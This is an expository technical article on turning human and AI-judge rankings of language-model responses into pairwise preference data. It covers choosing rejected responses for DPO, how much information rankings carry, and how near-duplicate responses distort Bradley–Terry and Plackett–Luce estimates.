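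The position of a tie in a ranking affects which pairs are safe to use. In the CoVal record quoted earlier, A>B>C=D, both A and B are separators, so all five ordered pairs are safe. The ranking A=B>C>D also yields five ordered pairs, but its only separator is C, so only C's win over D is safe. With three candidates, a tie for first place has the same form as naming only the worst, the case that gave 2.5:1. Strictly, neither ranking meets Khetan and Oh's second condition, because people choose where to tie, probably based on how close the responses are.

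### Which rejected response to keep

Many developers now have an AI model score several responses to each prompt, then keep a single pair. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another model score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Whole-number scores often tie. When they did, the developers chose one response at random from those tied for highest and up to two from those tied for lowest, so a prompt with a tie at the bottom could contribute two pairs.

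Best against worst is the inconsistent splitting, but these developers are not trying to estimate odds. They use the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to

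(original probability) × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that the developer picks. Changing which responses end up as rejected changes this ratio and therefore the trained model. If the only effect were to stretch every preference by the same factor, a larger β would cancel it. The three-candidate formula shows that the stretch is not uniform, so how much it matters is a question for experiments.

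Pan and colleagues scored five responses per prompt with a reward model, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark of 805 instructions. On one set of prompts, when the best response was always chosen, the win rate was 36.5% with the worst response rejected and between 33.6% and 34.5% with the three alternatives. When the worst response was always rejected, lowering the quality of the chosen response cut the win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%. Which response was chosen therefore mattered much more than which was rejected. Across their five benchmarks, however, the effect of the rejected response showed no steady trend. They also cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with the worst worked about as well as pairing it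 with a random other response.

When a prompt has many candidate responses, the worst one is a poor choice for the rejected response in a pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, and models trained on pairs of the best and worst responses stopped improving or got worse. They then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores, from the minimum to the maximum, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean generally worked best. For one Llama model, pairing such a response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst. Pairs whose scores were too close did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% in one case.

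These results are compatible. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 responses lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the worst of 200 about 2.7. Pan and colleagues' worst response was therefore a fairly ordinary bad answer, while Xiao and colleagues' was an outlier. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for one that is two standard deviations below the mean, although on a bell curve the worst of five would usually score higher. The exact position of the rejected response probably matters less than avoiding both extremes.

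Developers still disagree about whether the rejected response should be much worse than the chosen one or only slightly worse. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives that, when the chosen responses come from the original model, the rejected ones should over-represent responses that the desired model would produce less often than the original does. Identifying those responses depends on the desired model, which the developer does not yet have.

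## How many independent comparisons is a ranking worth?

Splitting a ranking of four responses into all six pairs gives consistent utility estimates if people rank by the Plackett–Luce model. But the six labels hold less information than six separate judgements would, because they all come from one person looking once at four responses. If the four responses are evenly matched, the six labels are worth 3.6 independent comparisons. If the person only picks the best of the four, the three labels that result are worth 1.5.

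### Why labels from one ranking are correlated

Suppose people like three candidates, a, b and c, equally, so that all six rankings are equally likely. Then a beats b half the time and beats c half the time. It beats both whenever it comes first, which happens a third of the time. If the two labels were independent, a would beat both only a quarter of the time. The covariance of the labels is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each label has a variance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3.

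In the Plackett–Luce model, labels that share a candidate are correlated because they share the random noise added to that candidate's utility. If a's noise is large and positive, a will probably beat both b and c. The labels "a beats b" and "c beats d" are independent because they have no noise in common.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this property, which it takes from a 2004 paper by Hunter. An algorithm that splits K candidates into non-overlapping pairs gets K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down) from a single ranking. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses the same pairing to test whether two groups of people have the same preferences. The analyst must pair the candidates without looking at the ranking, since pairing first place with second would bring back the bias of adjacent pairs.

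Under the model, someone who ranked ten copies of response A and ten of response B would provide ten independent comparisons of A with B. Wang and colleagues doubt that real people behave this way, and suggest that the gain may be an artifact of the model.

The point about the copies is surely right, and the problem also arises with ordinary responses. Suppose half of all people always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. If a and c are short and b and d are long, then whoever prefers a to b also prefers c to d. Across the population, each label is equally likely to go either way, but the two labels always agree, so together they are worth one comparison. The model leaves this out because it treats every difference between people as independent noise on each candidate.

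### Counting the information

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. It adds up over independent observations, and in large samples the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the information. It is therefore a natural unit for measuring how many independent comparisons a ranking can replace.

The following derivation assumes that the Plackett–Luce model holds and that all the candidates have equal utilities. A choice in which a candidate has probability p of winning carries p(1 − p) of information about that candidate's utility. With m candidates, p is 1/m, and adding up over all of them gives

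m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m) = 1 − 1/m

For a pair this is 1/2. One choice from m candidates is therefore worth 2(1 − 1/m) pairwise comparisons, which is 1 for two candidates, 1.33 for three and 1.5 for four. (Adding up over candidates is fair here because they are interchangeable, so the information is spread evenly among them.)

**A full ranking.** The model builds a ranking of four from a choice among four, then a choice among three, then a choice between two. The ranking is therefore worth 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 comparisons. For K candidates the sum is

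2(K − H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

**A ranking split into all pairs.** Each candidate appears in K − 1 of the labels, and the fitted utilities depend on how many of these it wins. If the labels were independent, the number of wins would have a variance of (K − 1)/4. But each label has a correlation of 1/3 with each of the K − 2 others that involve the same candidate, which multiplies the variance by

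1 + (K − 2)/3 = (K + 1)/3

The K(K − 1)/2 labels are therefore worth only 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent ones.

**A single choice of the best.** Choosing the best of K candidates is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, by the formula for m candidates. If the analyst pairs the winner with each loser, this gives K − 1 labels, which overstates the information by a factor of K/2. With four evenly matched candidates, each has a one in four chance of winning three comparisons at once and a three in four chance of losing one. Because the three wins always come together, the variance is twice what independent labels would give. Splitting the choice into pairs loses no information when the candidates are evenly matched, so the only error is in the count.

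| What the analyst keeps | Worth in independent comparisons | K = 4: labels | K = 4: worth | K = 9: labels | K = 9: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, fitted directly | 2(K − H_K) | none | 3.83 | none | 12.3 |
| Full ranking, all pairs | 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) | 6 | 3.6 | 36 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, non-overlapping pairs | K/2, rounded down | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Best only, winner against each loser | 2(K − 1)/K | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.8 |

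Choosing the single best candidate is never worth more than two comparisons, however many candidates the person sees, whereas a full ranking gains nearly two for each candidate added to a long list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies algorithms that search for the best of many items by showing people small sets. It proves that seeing the top m places of each ranking, instead of only the winner, can cut the number of rankings needed by a factor of m. This matches the formula above, which makes the top three places in a ranking of nine worth 5.2 comparisons, about three times the 1.8 from the winner alone.

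Community Alignment has four times as many pairs as HH-RLHF, but at 1.5 independent comparisons per choice, those pairs are worth about 350,000 comparisons, only twice as many as HH-RLHF's. This estimate accounts only for dependence within a single choice. Both datasets are worth even less because they contain many choices made by the same person.

### When the candidates are not evenly matched

Real responses usually differ in quality, and the correlations depend on how much they differ. In the earlier example, candidates i, j and k have strengths 2, 1 and 1. Candidate i beats each of the others with probability 2/3 and beats both with probability 1/2, so its two labels have a correlation of 1/4. The two labels for j have a correlation of about 0.35. If an analyst uses all pairs to estimate how much better i is than the other two, the reported variance is too small by a factor of 1.25, compared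 with 1.33 for three equal candidates. The equal-utility formula is thus a fair guide when differences are moderate.

Lopsided comparisons are also less informative. When one response beats another nine times in ten, p(1 − p) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even match, so the label carries about a third as much information about the utility gap. An obviously bad response therefore adds much less information to a set than the table suggests. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a related result by Xu and Kankanhalli that, when preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one predicted preference can cause large changes in others under both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, although Plackett–Luce is provably less sensitive.

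### A right estimate with a wrong error bar

Correlation between the labels makes the usual standard error too small, though it does not bias the all-pairs estimate. Standard logistic regression software calculates the error as if every label were an independent observation. The true error depends on how much each candidate's share of wins varies from one set of rankings to another, and correlation increases that variation.

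Suppose 400 people each rank the same four responses, and response a wins 53% of its 1,200 comparisons. Treating the labels as independent gives a 95% interval of about 50.2% to 55.8%, so response a appears to be better than average. The correct variance is 5/3 times as large, which widens the interval to about 49.3% to 56.7%. This interval includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance.

The remedy is to treat each ranking, rather than each label, as one observation. For every label in a ranking, the analyst takes the difference between the outcome and the model's predicted probability, then adds up what these differences contribute to the fit over the whole ranking. The spread of these totals across rankings replaces the spread the regression assumed. Zhu and colleagues derive the variance of the all-pairs estimate in this form when utility is a weighted sum of features. An analyst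 can get much the same answer by repeatedly resampling whole rankings with replacement, refitting the model each time, and measuring how much the estimates vary.

This works because different rankings are independent even though the labels within each are not. Han and Xu explain that the dependence within a ranking changes the variance of the estimate, but the estimate still follows a bell curve in large samples. The correction also does not require the Plackett–Luce model to be right. If people differ in their taste for short answers, the totals for each ranking will vary more, and the standard error will grow to reflect that. But if one person supplies many rankings, those rankings are no longer independent, and the analyst has to group the labels by person instead.

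An analyst could also avoid correlation within rankings by keeping only one pair from each. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), many academic studies keep only the best- and worst-scoring responses. This biases the estimate, even though its error bars are valid. Drawing one pair at random from each ranking gives an unbiased estimate and needs no correction, but it discards about three quarters of the information in a ranking of four.

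### Is it better to fit the ranking directly?

Fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly to a ranking uses all the information in it, if the model is right. Zhu and colleagues prove that both this method and splitting rankings into all pairs converge on the true weights, but that the direct fit has lower variance in large samples. They also simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine candidates, with utilities based on three random features. As the number of rankings grew, the direct fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine candidates than with four.

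Judging by the table, this advantage is modest. At equal utilities, splitting makes the standard error about 3% larger with four candidates and 7% larger with nine, and the increase never exceeds 16%, however long the ranking. Han and Xu likewise found in simulations that the standard deviation was only slightly larger with all pairs.

Splitting rankings into pairs can make the uncertainty easier to calculate. Han and Xu's formula for the variance of the all-pairs estimate needs only the probabilities of orderings among two or three candidates at a time. Their formula for the direct fit runs over every possible order, which takes 720 times as much work for eight candidates. It was too slow for their data on horse races, which had up to 14 runners. For the direct fit, an analyst can avoid this calculation by using the curvature of the log-likelihood at the observed rankings instead of averaging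 over all possible ones.

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) found that splitting rankings into pairs performed better than the direct fit in their experiments. Their algorithm also chooses which responses to show next, and for the direct fit this step requires an average over possible rankings, which they could only approximate. They attribute the difference in performance to errors in this approximation, so their result, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, reflects a computational difficulty and doesn't show that pairs contain more information.

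### Do longer rankings help in theory?

A ranking of nine responses clearly contains more information than a ranking of two, but for some years the published upper bounds on error did not reflect this. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the direct fit grows with K², so going from two candidates to four makes the bound four times larger. They suspect their analysis is loose, because their bound for splitting the ranking into all pairs doesn't grow this way. According to Lee and colleagues, two later analyses had bounds that grow with K³.

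Lee and colleagues obtained a bound that improves. In their setting, a prompt arrives in each of T rounds, the algorithm selects a set of up to K responses, and a person ranks the set according to the Plackett–Luce model. Afterwards the algorithm must pick a response for each prompt. Its error is the average utility lost by not picking the best one. If d is the number of features that determine utility and |S_t| is the number of responses shown in round t, the error is at most of the order of

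(d / T) × √(1/|S_1| + 1/|S_2| + … + 1/|S_T|)

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible as T grows. When every set has K responses, this equals d/√(KT), so doubling the length of the rankings halves the number of rankings needed for the same guarantee.

This agrees with the information count, since a long ranking is worth roughly 2K comparisons and standard errors shrink with the square root of the information. By this count, the gain is larger for short rankings, because going from two candidates to four multiplies the information by 3.8. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of d/(K√T). That bound would allow an improvement by a factor of √K, but the information count suggests that no such improvement is possible, at least for evenly matched candidates, because the information grows in proportion to K, not K².

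The bound depends on choosing the sets well. The algorithm, M-AUPO, starts with the pair whose comparison would be most informative given the data so far. It then adds responses one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty in the set does not fall. In simulations with 100 candidates and five features, Lee and colleagues varied the maximum set size from 2 to 10, and the error after 200 rounds fell as the sets grew. With a maximum of five and each ranking split into all its pairs, the final error was 0.02 for M-AUPO and 0.07 for random sets of five, so the choice of responses also mattered a good deal.

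They repeated the experiment with real questions and answers from two datasets, TREC-DL and Nectar, using 5,000 prompts from each and sets of up to seven answers. The error again fell as the sets grew. However, the researchers generated the rankings from "true" utilities supplied by a reward model, and no person ranked the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works with realistic text when its assumptions about people hold, but not that seven human-ranked answers are better than two.

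There is less to gain when people only name a favourite. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that choosing the best of m items instead of the better of two changes the error only by a constant factor. As the number of choices grows, the error falls at the same rate in both cases. This is consistent with the limit of two comparisons per choice.

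In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe a robot-learning system that shows a person three possible movements. It asks for a full ranking because asking only for the favourite would lose the person's preference between the other two. By the formulas above, the ranking is worth 2.33 comparisons and the favourite alone 1.33. Their user study of 15 people compared the whole system with learning from demonstrations, so it does not isolate the benefit of ranking.

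### The cost of ranking more candidates

These results are all per ranking, but developers pay for annotators' time. A ranking of four is better value than separate pairwise comparisons only if it takes less than 3.83 times as long as one comparison. Whether it does depends on which parts of the task take up the time.

If people spend most of their time reading, full rankings are efficient. A pair provides one comparison for two responses read, or 0.5 per response. A ranking of four provides 0.96 per response, and a ranking of nine provides 1.37. Picking the best of four provides only 0.38, less than showing the same four responses as two separate pairs. Designers may still have other good reasons to show four, such as exposing people to a wider range of answers.

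Ranking loses its advantage when annotators spend most of their time deciding rather than reading. Someone who sorts four responses by comparing two at a time needs at least 4.6 decisions on average, because there are 24 possible orders and each decision at best halves the number that remain. The ranking is worth 3.83 comparisons. Sorting nine responses takes at least 18.5 decisions on average, and the ranking is worth 12.3 comparisons. Judging separate pairs would give one full comparison per decision. Ranking is therefore better suited to long answers to the same question, and separate pairs to short answers that are hard to tell apart.

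Larger sets may also make people less reliable. Shah and colleagues state that noise increases with the number of items shown, and cite Saaty and Ozdemir's (2003) advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven. Zhu and colleagues cite the same advice, and both papers limit their theory to small sets for this reason. Neither measures how quickly noise grows, and Shah and colleagues say that finding the best number of items would need a more refined analysis.

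The information in a ranking is inversely proportional to the square of the noise. If ranking nine responses were twice as noisy as ranking four, the ranking of nine would be worth about 3.1 comparisons instead of 12.3, which is less than the ranking of four is worth. The extra noise would also halve the fitted utility gaps, turning odds of 4:1 into 2:1. An analyst who pooled rankings of both lengths would then be mixing utilities on different scales.

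An analyst can check for part of this problem in existing data by fitting the first-place choices and the lower choices separately, then comparing the gaps between the estimated utilities. Under the Plackett–Luce model, both fits should give the same utilities. If people take less care over the lower places, the gaps from those choices will be smaller, and the ranking will be worth less than the table implies. Measuring the effect of set size requires an experiment in which people judge the same responses as pairs and as rankings of several lengths, with the time recorded for each.

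## Does the preference between two responses depend on what else is shown?

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses equal the ratio of their weights, whatever else is shown. Statisticians call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. It tends to fail when some candidates are near-copies of each other, which is common when language models write them. Researchers have measured small failures in AI judges, and there is little evidence from people. But the candidate set also affects datasets of separate pairs, because adding new responses can reverse the fitted order of two responses already in the dataset.

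### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard counterexample goes back to a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* illustrates it with a car and a bus that take equally long and travellers who care only about travel time. Half of them drive. If the bus company then paints half of its red buses blue, nobody has a reason to stop driving, so the car keeps its half and each colour of bus gets a quarter. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that holds these odds at 1:1 must give each option a third, so it predicts that repainting the buses makes a third of drivers switch to the bus.

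The same thing can happen with responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer informative ones, and the screen shows three nearly identical concise answers and one informative one. Each concise answer wins 20% of the time and the informative one wins 40%. An analyst who pairs the winner with each loser finds that the informative answer beats each concise one by 2:1, even though people prefer concise answers by 3:2. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) warns of this and reports "egregious behavior" when training queries include four responses instead of two.

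Full rankings would avoid the problem. The 60% would rank all three concise answers above the informative one, so splitting the rankings into all pairs would give the correct 3:2 ratio. This assumes only that people rank two responses in the same order whatever else is shown. Community Alignment's data only allow pairing the winner with each loser, which relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

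### Correlated utilities and the nested logit

In these models, a response's utility on a given occasion is an average plus a random part. According to the documentation for the statistics package Stata, only models whose random parts are independent across options have the property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nearly identical responses share much of their random part, since someone who happens to like one will probably like the other.

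In a larger set, near-copies split the votes of the people who like them. In a head-to-head comparison between two near-copies, the shared part cancels out and the few remaining differences decide the vote, so the better copy wins more often than its general appeal implies. If the random parts of the two utilities are Gaussian with equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A given utility gap then counts for 1/√(1 − ρ) times as much as it would between unrelated responses, or 1.41 times if ρ is 0.5.

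The nested logit is the usual way to add this to a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model. It puts similar options in a group called a nest, and a person chooses between nests and then within one. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in the nest are. When the screen shows only two options and both are in the same nest,

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)/λ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap divided by λ. At λ = 1 the odds are unchanged, and at λ = 0.5 odds of 2:1 become 4:1.

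The same λ applies to larger sets. Two equally good buses in one nest have a combined weight of 2^λ against the car's weight of 1, so the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is a third when λ is 1, 41% when λ is 0.5, and nearly half when λ is close to 0. If the nested logit holds, an analyst can therefore use how decisively one near-copy beats another to predict how they split votes.

### Near-copies on Arena

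Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this decisiveness in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds of i over j = k × (u_i − u_j)

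with k fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs and one multiplier for each kind of relationship. They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier k | 95% interval | k with ties as half-wins | k in a 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
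| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

The effect persisted in most of the checks. Giving every model a separate score each week, to allow for changes after launch, left the multipliers almost unchanged. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more, because related models tie more often (44% of votes for versions, 35% for unrelated pairs). Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, removes about half of the excess. The 2025 release has only a thirteenth as many votes, so none of its three multipliers is precise, but together they differ clearly from 1.

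Similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. In the 2025 data, wording similarity explained nearly all of the family effect, but in the 2024 data the family labels still added information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) offers a theory in which a nearly even split may mean that people overlooked the differences. Under that theory, pairs that are hard to tell apart should look less decisive, but among voters who picked a winner, near-copies looked more decisive.

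Correcting for family relationships between models has little effect on the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction moved the average model by 2.2 points on Arena's chess-style scale. The largest move was 8 points, equivalent to about one percentage point of win rate. No related versions or sizes swapped places. On held-out votes, the uncorrected log-odds between related models were about 9% too small.

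The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, 1,000 votes directly between two such models estimated the win rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The same number of votes against other opponents gave an error of 3 points, most of which would remain however many votes the lab collected. These simulations assume the fitted multipliers are right. When Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers from the 2024 data to newer models, they could not establish that the predicted odds improved.

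### Adding a near-copy to the screen

Arena shows only two responses at a time, so its votes cannot show whether a near-copy of a response takes votes from the original. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgements in all.

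The main test compared two sets of three answers. Both sets included the same original answer and an outsider from an unrelated model. The third answer was from a sibling of the original's model in one set and an unrelated model of similar strength in the other. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing the outsider over the original should be the same in both sets. If the sibling's answer takes votes mostly from the original, those odds should be higher in the set with the sibling. If all four answers were equally strong and the sibling's were an exact copy of the original, the odds would double, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds.

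When Bakshi and colleagues pooled the choices over prompts, the measured shift was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which raises the odds by about a tenth. When they compared odds within each prompt, the shift was +0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, showed a clear shift within prompts (+0.12 each), and two did not.

Pooling prompts can create a shift even if the third answer doesn't influence any judge. Suppose that both siblings are four times as strong as the outsider on half the prompts and a quarter as strong on the other half, and that the unrelated answer is always as strong as the outsider. On each prompt, the odds of choosing the outsider over the first sibling are the same whatever the third answer is. But the pooled odds are 0.79:1 when the third answer is the unrelated one and 1.27:1 when it is the second sibling. Siblings in the experiment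 tended to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the pooled result.

The pooled shift is the relevant one for a leaderboard, which gives each model one score across all prompts. A reward model scores a response given its prompt, so the smaller figure, which is compatible with no effect, is a better guide to the error from splitting choices into pairs.

AI judges may also differ from people in how they respond to a set of options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models' own choices against six axioms of economic theory and found that they violated independence of irrelevant alternatives most. The largest violations came from models that strongly favoured options by their position. Bakshi and colleagues reduced this problem by rotating the answers and, in a separate analysis, accounting for position habits, but their result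 covers only four judges.

PRISM's opening ratings provide evidence from people. After adjusting for each model's average and spread, ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for two models from one lab, 0.27 for two sizes of a model and 0.14 for unrelated models. By the Gaussian formula, a correlation of 0.50 against a baseline of 0.14 implies a multiplier of 1.31, close to Arena's 1.37.

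The effect on people's choices was much less clear. Across the two pairs of versions in PRISM, the shift towards the outsider was +0.17, with an interval that includes zero. For sizes and for models from one lab, it was close to zero. Only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 showed a clear shift, of +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). People's ratings of related models are correlated, as the theory requires, but the evidence that this changes their choices comes from a single pair of models.

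Bakshi and colleagues also cannot say why votes between near-copies are more decisive. Each voter may focus on the few details that differ, or voters may disagree about features that sibling models share. Either explanation would produce the same votes.

### What pairs cannot reveal and triples can

Suppose three responses are equally good on average. Annotators would then split 50:50 on every pair, whether the three utilities are independent or two of the responses are near-copies, so we can't distinguish these cases with pairwise labels, however many we collect. We can distinguish them by asking annotators to choose the best of the three. Independent responses would each win a third of the time, while two near-copies would win about a quarter of the time each and the other response about half.

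*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result for three or more candidates whose utilities follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce the same pairwise probabilities, but only one produces a given set of three-way probabilities.

The theorem needs some conventions, because adding the same random amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes no choices. The averages and the random parts must each sum to zero across candidates, and the total variance must equal the number of candidates. The utilities must also have no other exact dependence, which rules out perfect copies.

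The proof starts from the fact that everyone who prefers j to k either picks j as the best of i, j and k, or ranks i above j above k. So the share of people who rank i above j above k is the share who prefer j to k minus the share who pick j as the best of the three. Pairwise and best-of-three choices together therefore determine the share of people with each of the six possible rankings.

The pairwise choices are still needed here because the best-of-three shares supply only two independent numbers, and there are four unknowns (two average gaps, and two numbers describing their relative spread and correlation).

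The estimator turns the shares into averages and correlations as follows:

- For three candidates, it treats people's utility gaps as a cloud of points in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
- It rescales the plane so that the cloud is round. The share of people on each side of a line then gives the line's distance from the centre of the cloud.
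- The shares in the slices give the angles between the lines. Together with the distances, they determine the averages and correlations, up to an unknown scale.
- With n candidates, it solves roughly n² such triples and uses the pairs they have in common to put them on one scale.

The finite-sample guarantee assumes that the algorithm chooses which triples to show, that people rank all three candidates, and that every possible ranking of any triple has probability at least γ. To estimate every average and correlation to within ε, the number of rankings must grow as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. But their bound also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, which is always above 10¹⁸ because γ cannot exceed 1/6. The bound therefore shows that the task is feasible in principle but gives no usable sample size.

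Their experiments use ordinary maximum likelihood instead of this estimator. Given one person's ranking of four items, the fitted model had to predict the person's preference between two others. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The same model trained on pairs and a model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives were each right half the time, no better than guessing.

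The gains on real data were small. On a dataset of sushi preferences, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three training, 66% with the independence assumption and 65% with training on pairs. On one set of Netflix ratings, the best-of-three model and the model that assumes independence both reached 61%, while the model trained on pairs reached 56%. Fitting correlations to pairs can reduce accuracy because the model learns correlations that don't exist. All the real datasets concern items that many people judged, such as films and jokes, whereas most language-model responses appear in a single choice event.

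Bakshi and colleagues estimated something like a correlation from pairs alone. This is consistent with the theorem because they also assumed that all pairs with the same relationship share one multiplier. Analysts of reward-model data would need a similar assumption, for example that the correlation depends on how similarly the two responses are worded.

### Asking one model for different answers

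Designers can also avoid near-copies when they generate the candidates. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to write several responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

They measured the effect along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each of 21 language models produced four independent responses to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained a response that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival. Asking for diverse values raised these shares to 60%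 and 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither dimension.

To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues generated candidate responses to the opening prompts from PRISM in three ways. An AI judge chose the response that best expressed a given value, and the team trained Llama models on these choices. The table shows the share of comparisons that an 8-billion-parameter model won against the same model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The same AI judge decided the winners.

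| Value to learn | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, deliberately diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Diverse candidates from one model worked much better than independent samples from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues found similar gains with most other methods. One exception was putting ten examples of survival-oriented choices in the small model's prompt. The model then won 43% of comparisons with diverse candidates and 49% with the 21-model set. The experiment shows that training can pick up a consistent preference if the candidates differ in the relevant way. It does not test how well training recovers the preferences of real people, whose choices are less consistent and depend on more than one value.

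Choosing diverse responses does not remove the red-bus problem if the set also contains a default response, as the opening sets of Community Alignment do, because the default may resemble one of the others. In Zhang and colleagues' separate survey of 15,000 people, each participant chose among a default Llama response and three hand-picked responses (one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced). The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so it often resembled one of the hand-picked responses. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India.

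The main analysis excludes cases where people chose the default response. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want a self-expression answer, 40 want a survival answer, and half of the 60 choose the default. Excluding those 30 people leaves 30 choices for self-expression and 40 for survival, so self-expression appears to be the minority preference. The exclusion is correct if independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, but misleading if the default is nearly a copy of another response. Zhang and colleagues also report results with the default included, which lean more towards self-expression. Their conclusion that people within each country differ widely holds in both analyses.

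### Comparing utilities across datasets

Utility models fitted to datasets from two groups of people can give different numbers because the candidate sets differ, even if both groups have the same preferences. This makes it risky to compare the numbers to see, for instance, whether one group cares more about a feature.

The scales may differ. In PRISM's later turns, for example, people compare two samples from one model. If the multiplier of 1.37 for versions also applied to such samples, a true log-odds gap of 0.69 (odds of 2:1) would look like 0.95 (odds of 2.6:1), but nobody has established that it does. Bakshi and colleagues examined about 177,000 human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for two samples from one model, but only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training. They regard the question as unresolved.

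The order in which a model ranks two responses may also depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. In a dataset that compares only B and R, B wins at 3:2. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, R beats G every time while B beats G only 60% of the time, and the fitted Bradley–Terry model puts R ahead of B at about 1.4:1. People's preferences between B and R are the same in both datasets, but the model gives each response a single score, and R's score now also reflects its wins over G. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same reversal after training on simulated preferences. With two alternatives, the trained model almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. Adding a third made it switch almost entirely to the other of the original two.

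In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that near-copies can have this effect too. When a dataset compares every pair equally often, the fitted model ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the dataset. Adding near-copies of one response therefore gives comparisons against that kind of response more weight in the average. In their case study, simulated annotators with different tastes compared descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. Romance had the highest average utility in the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies.

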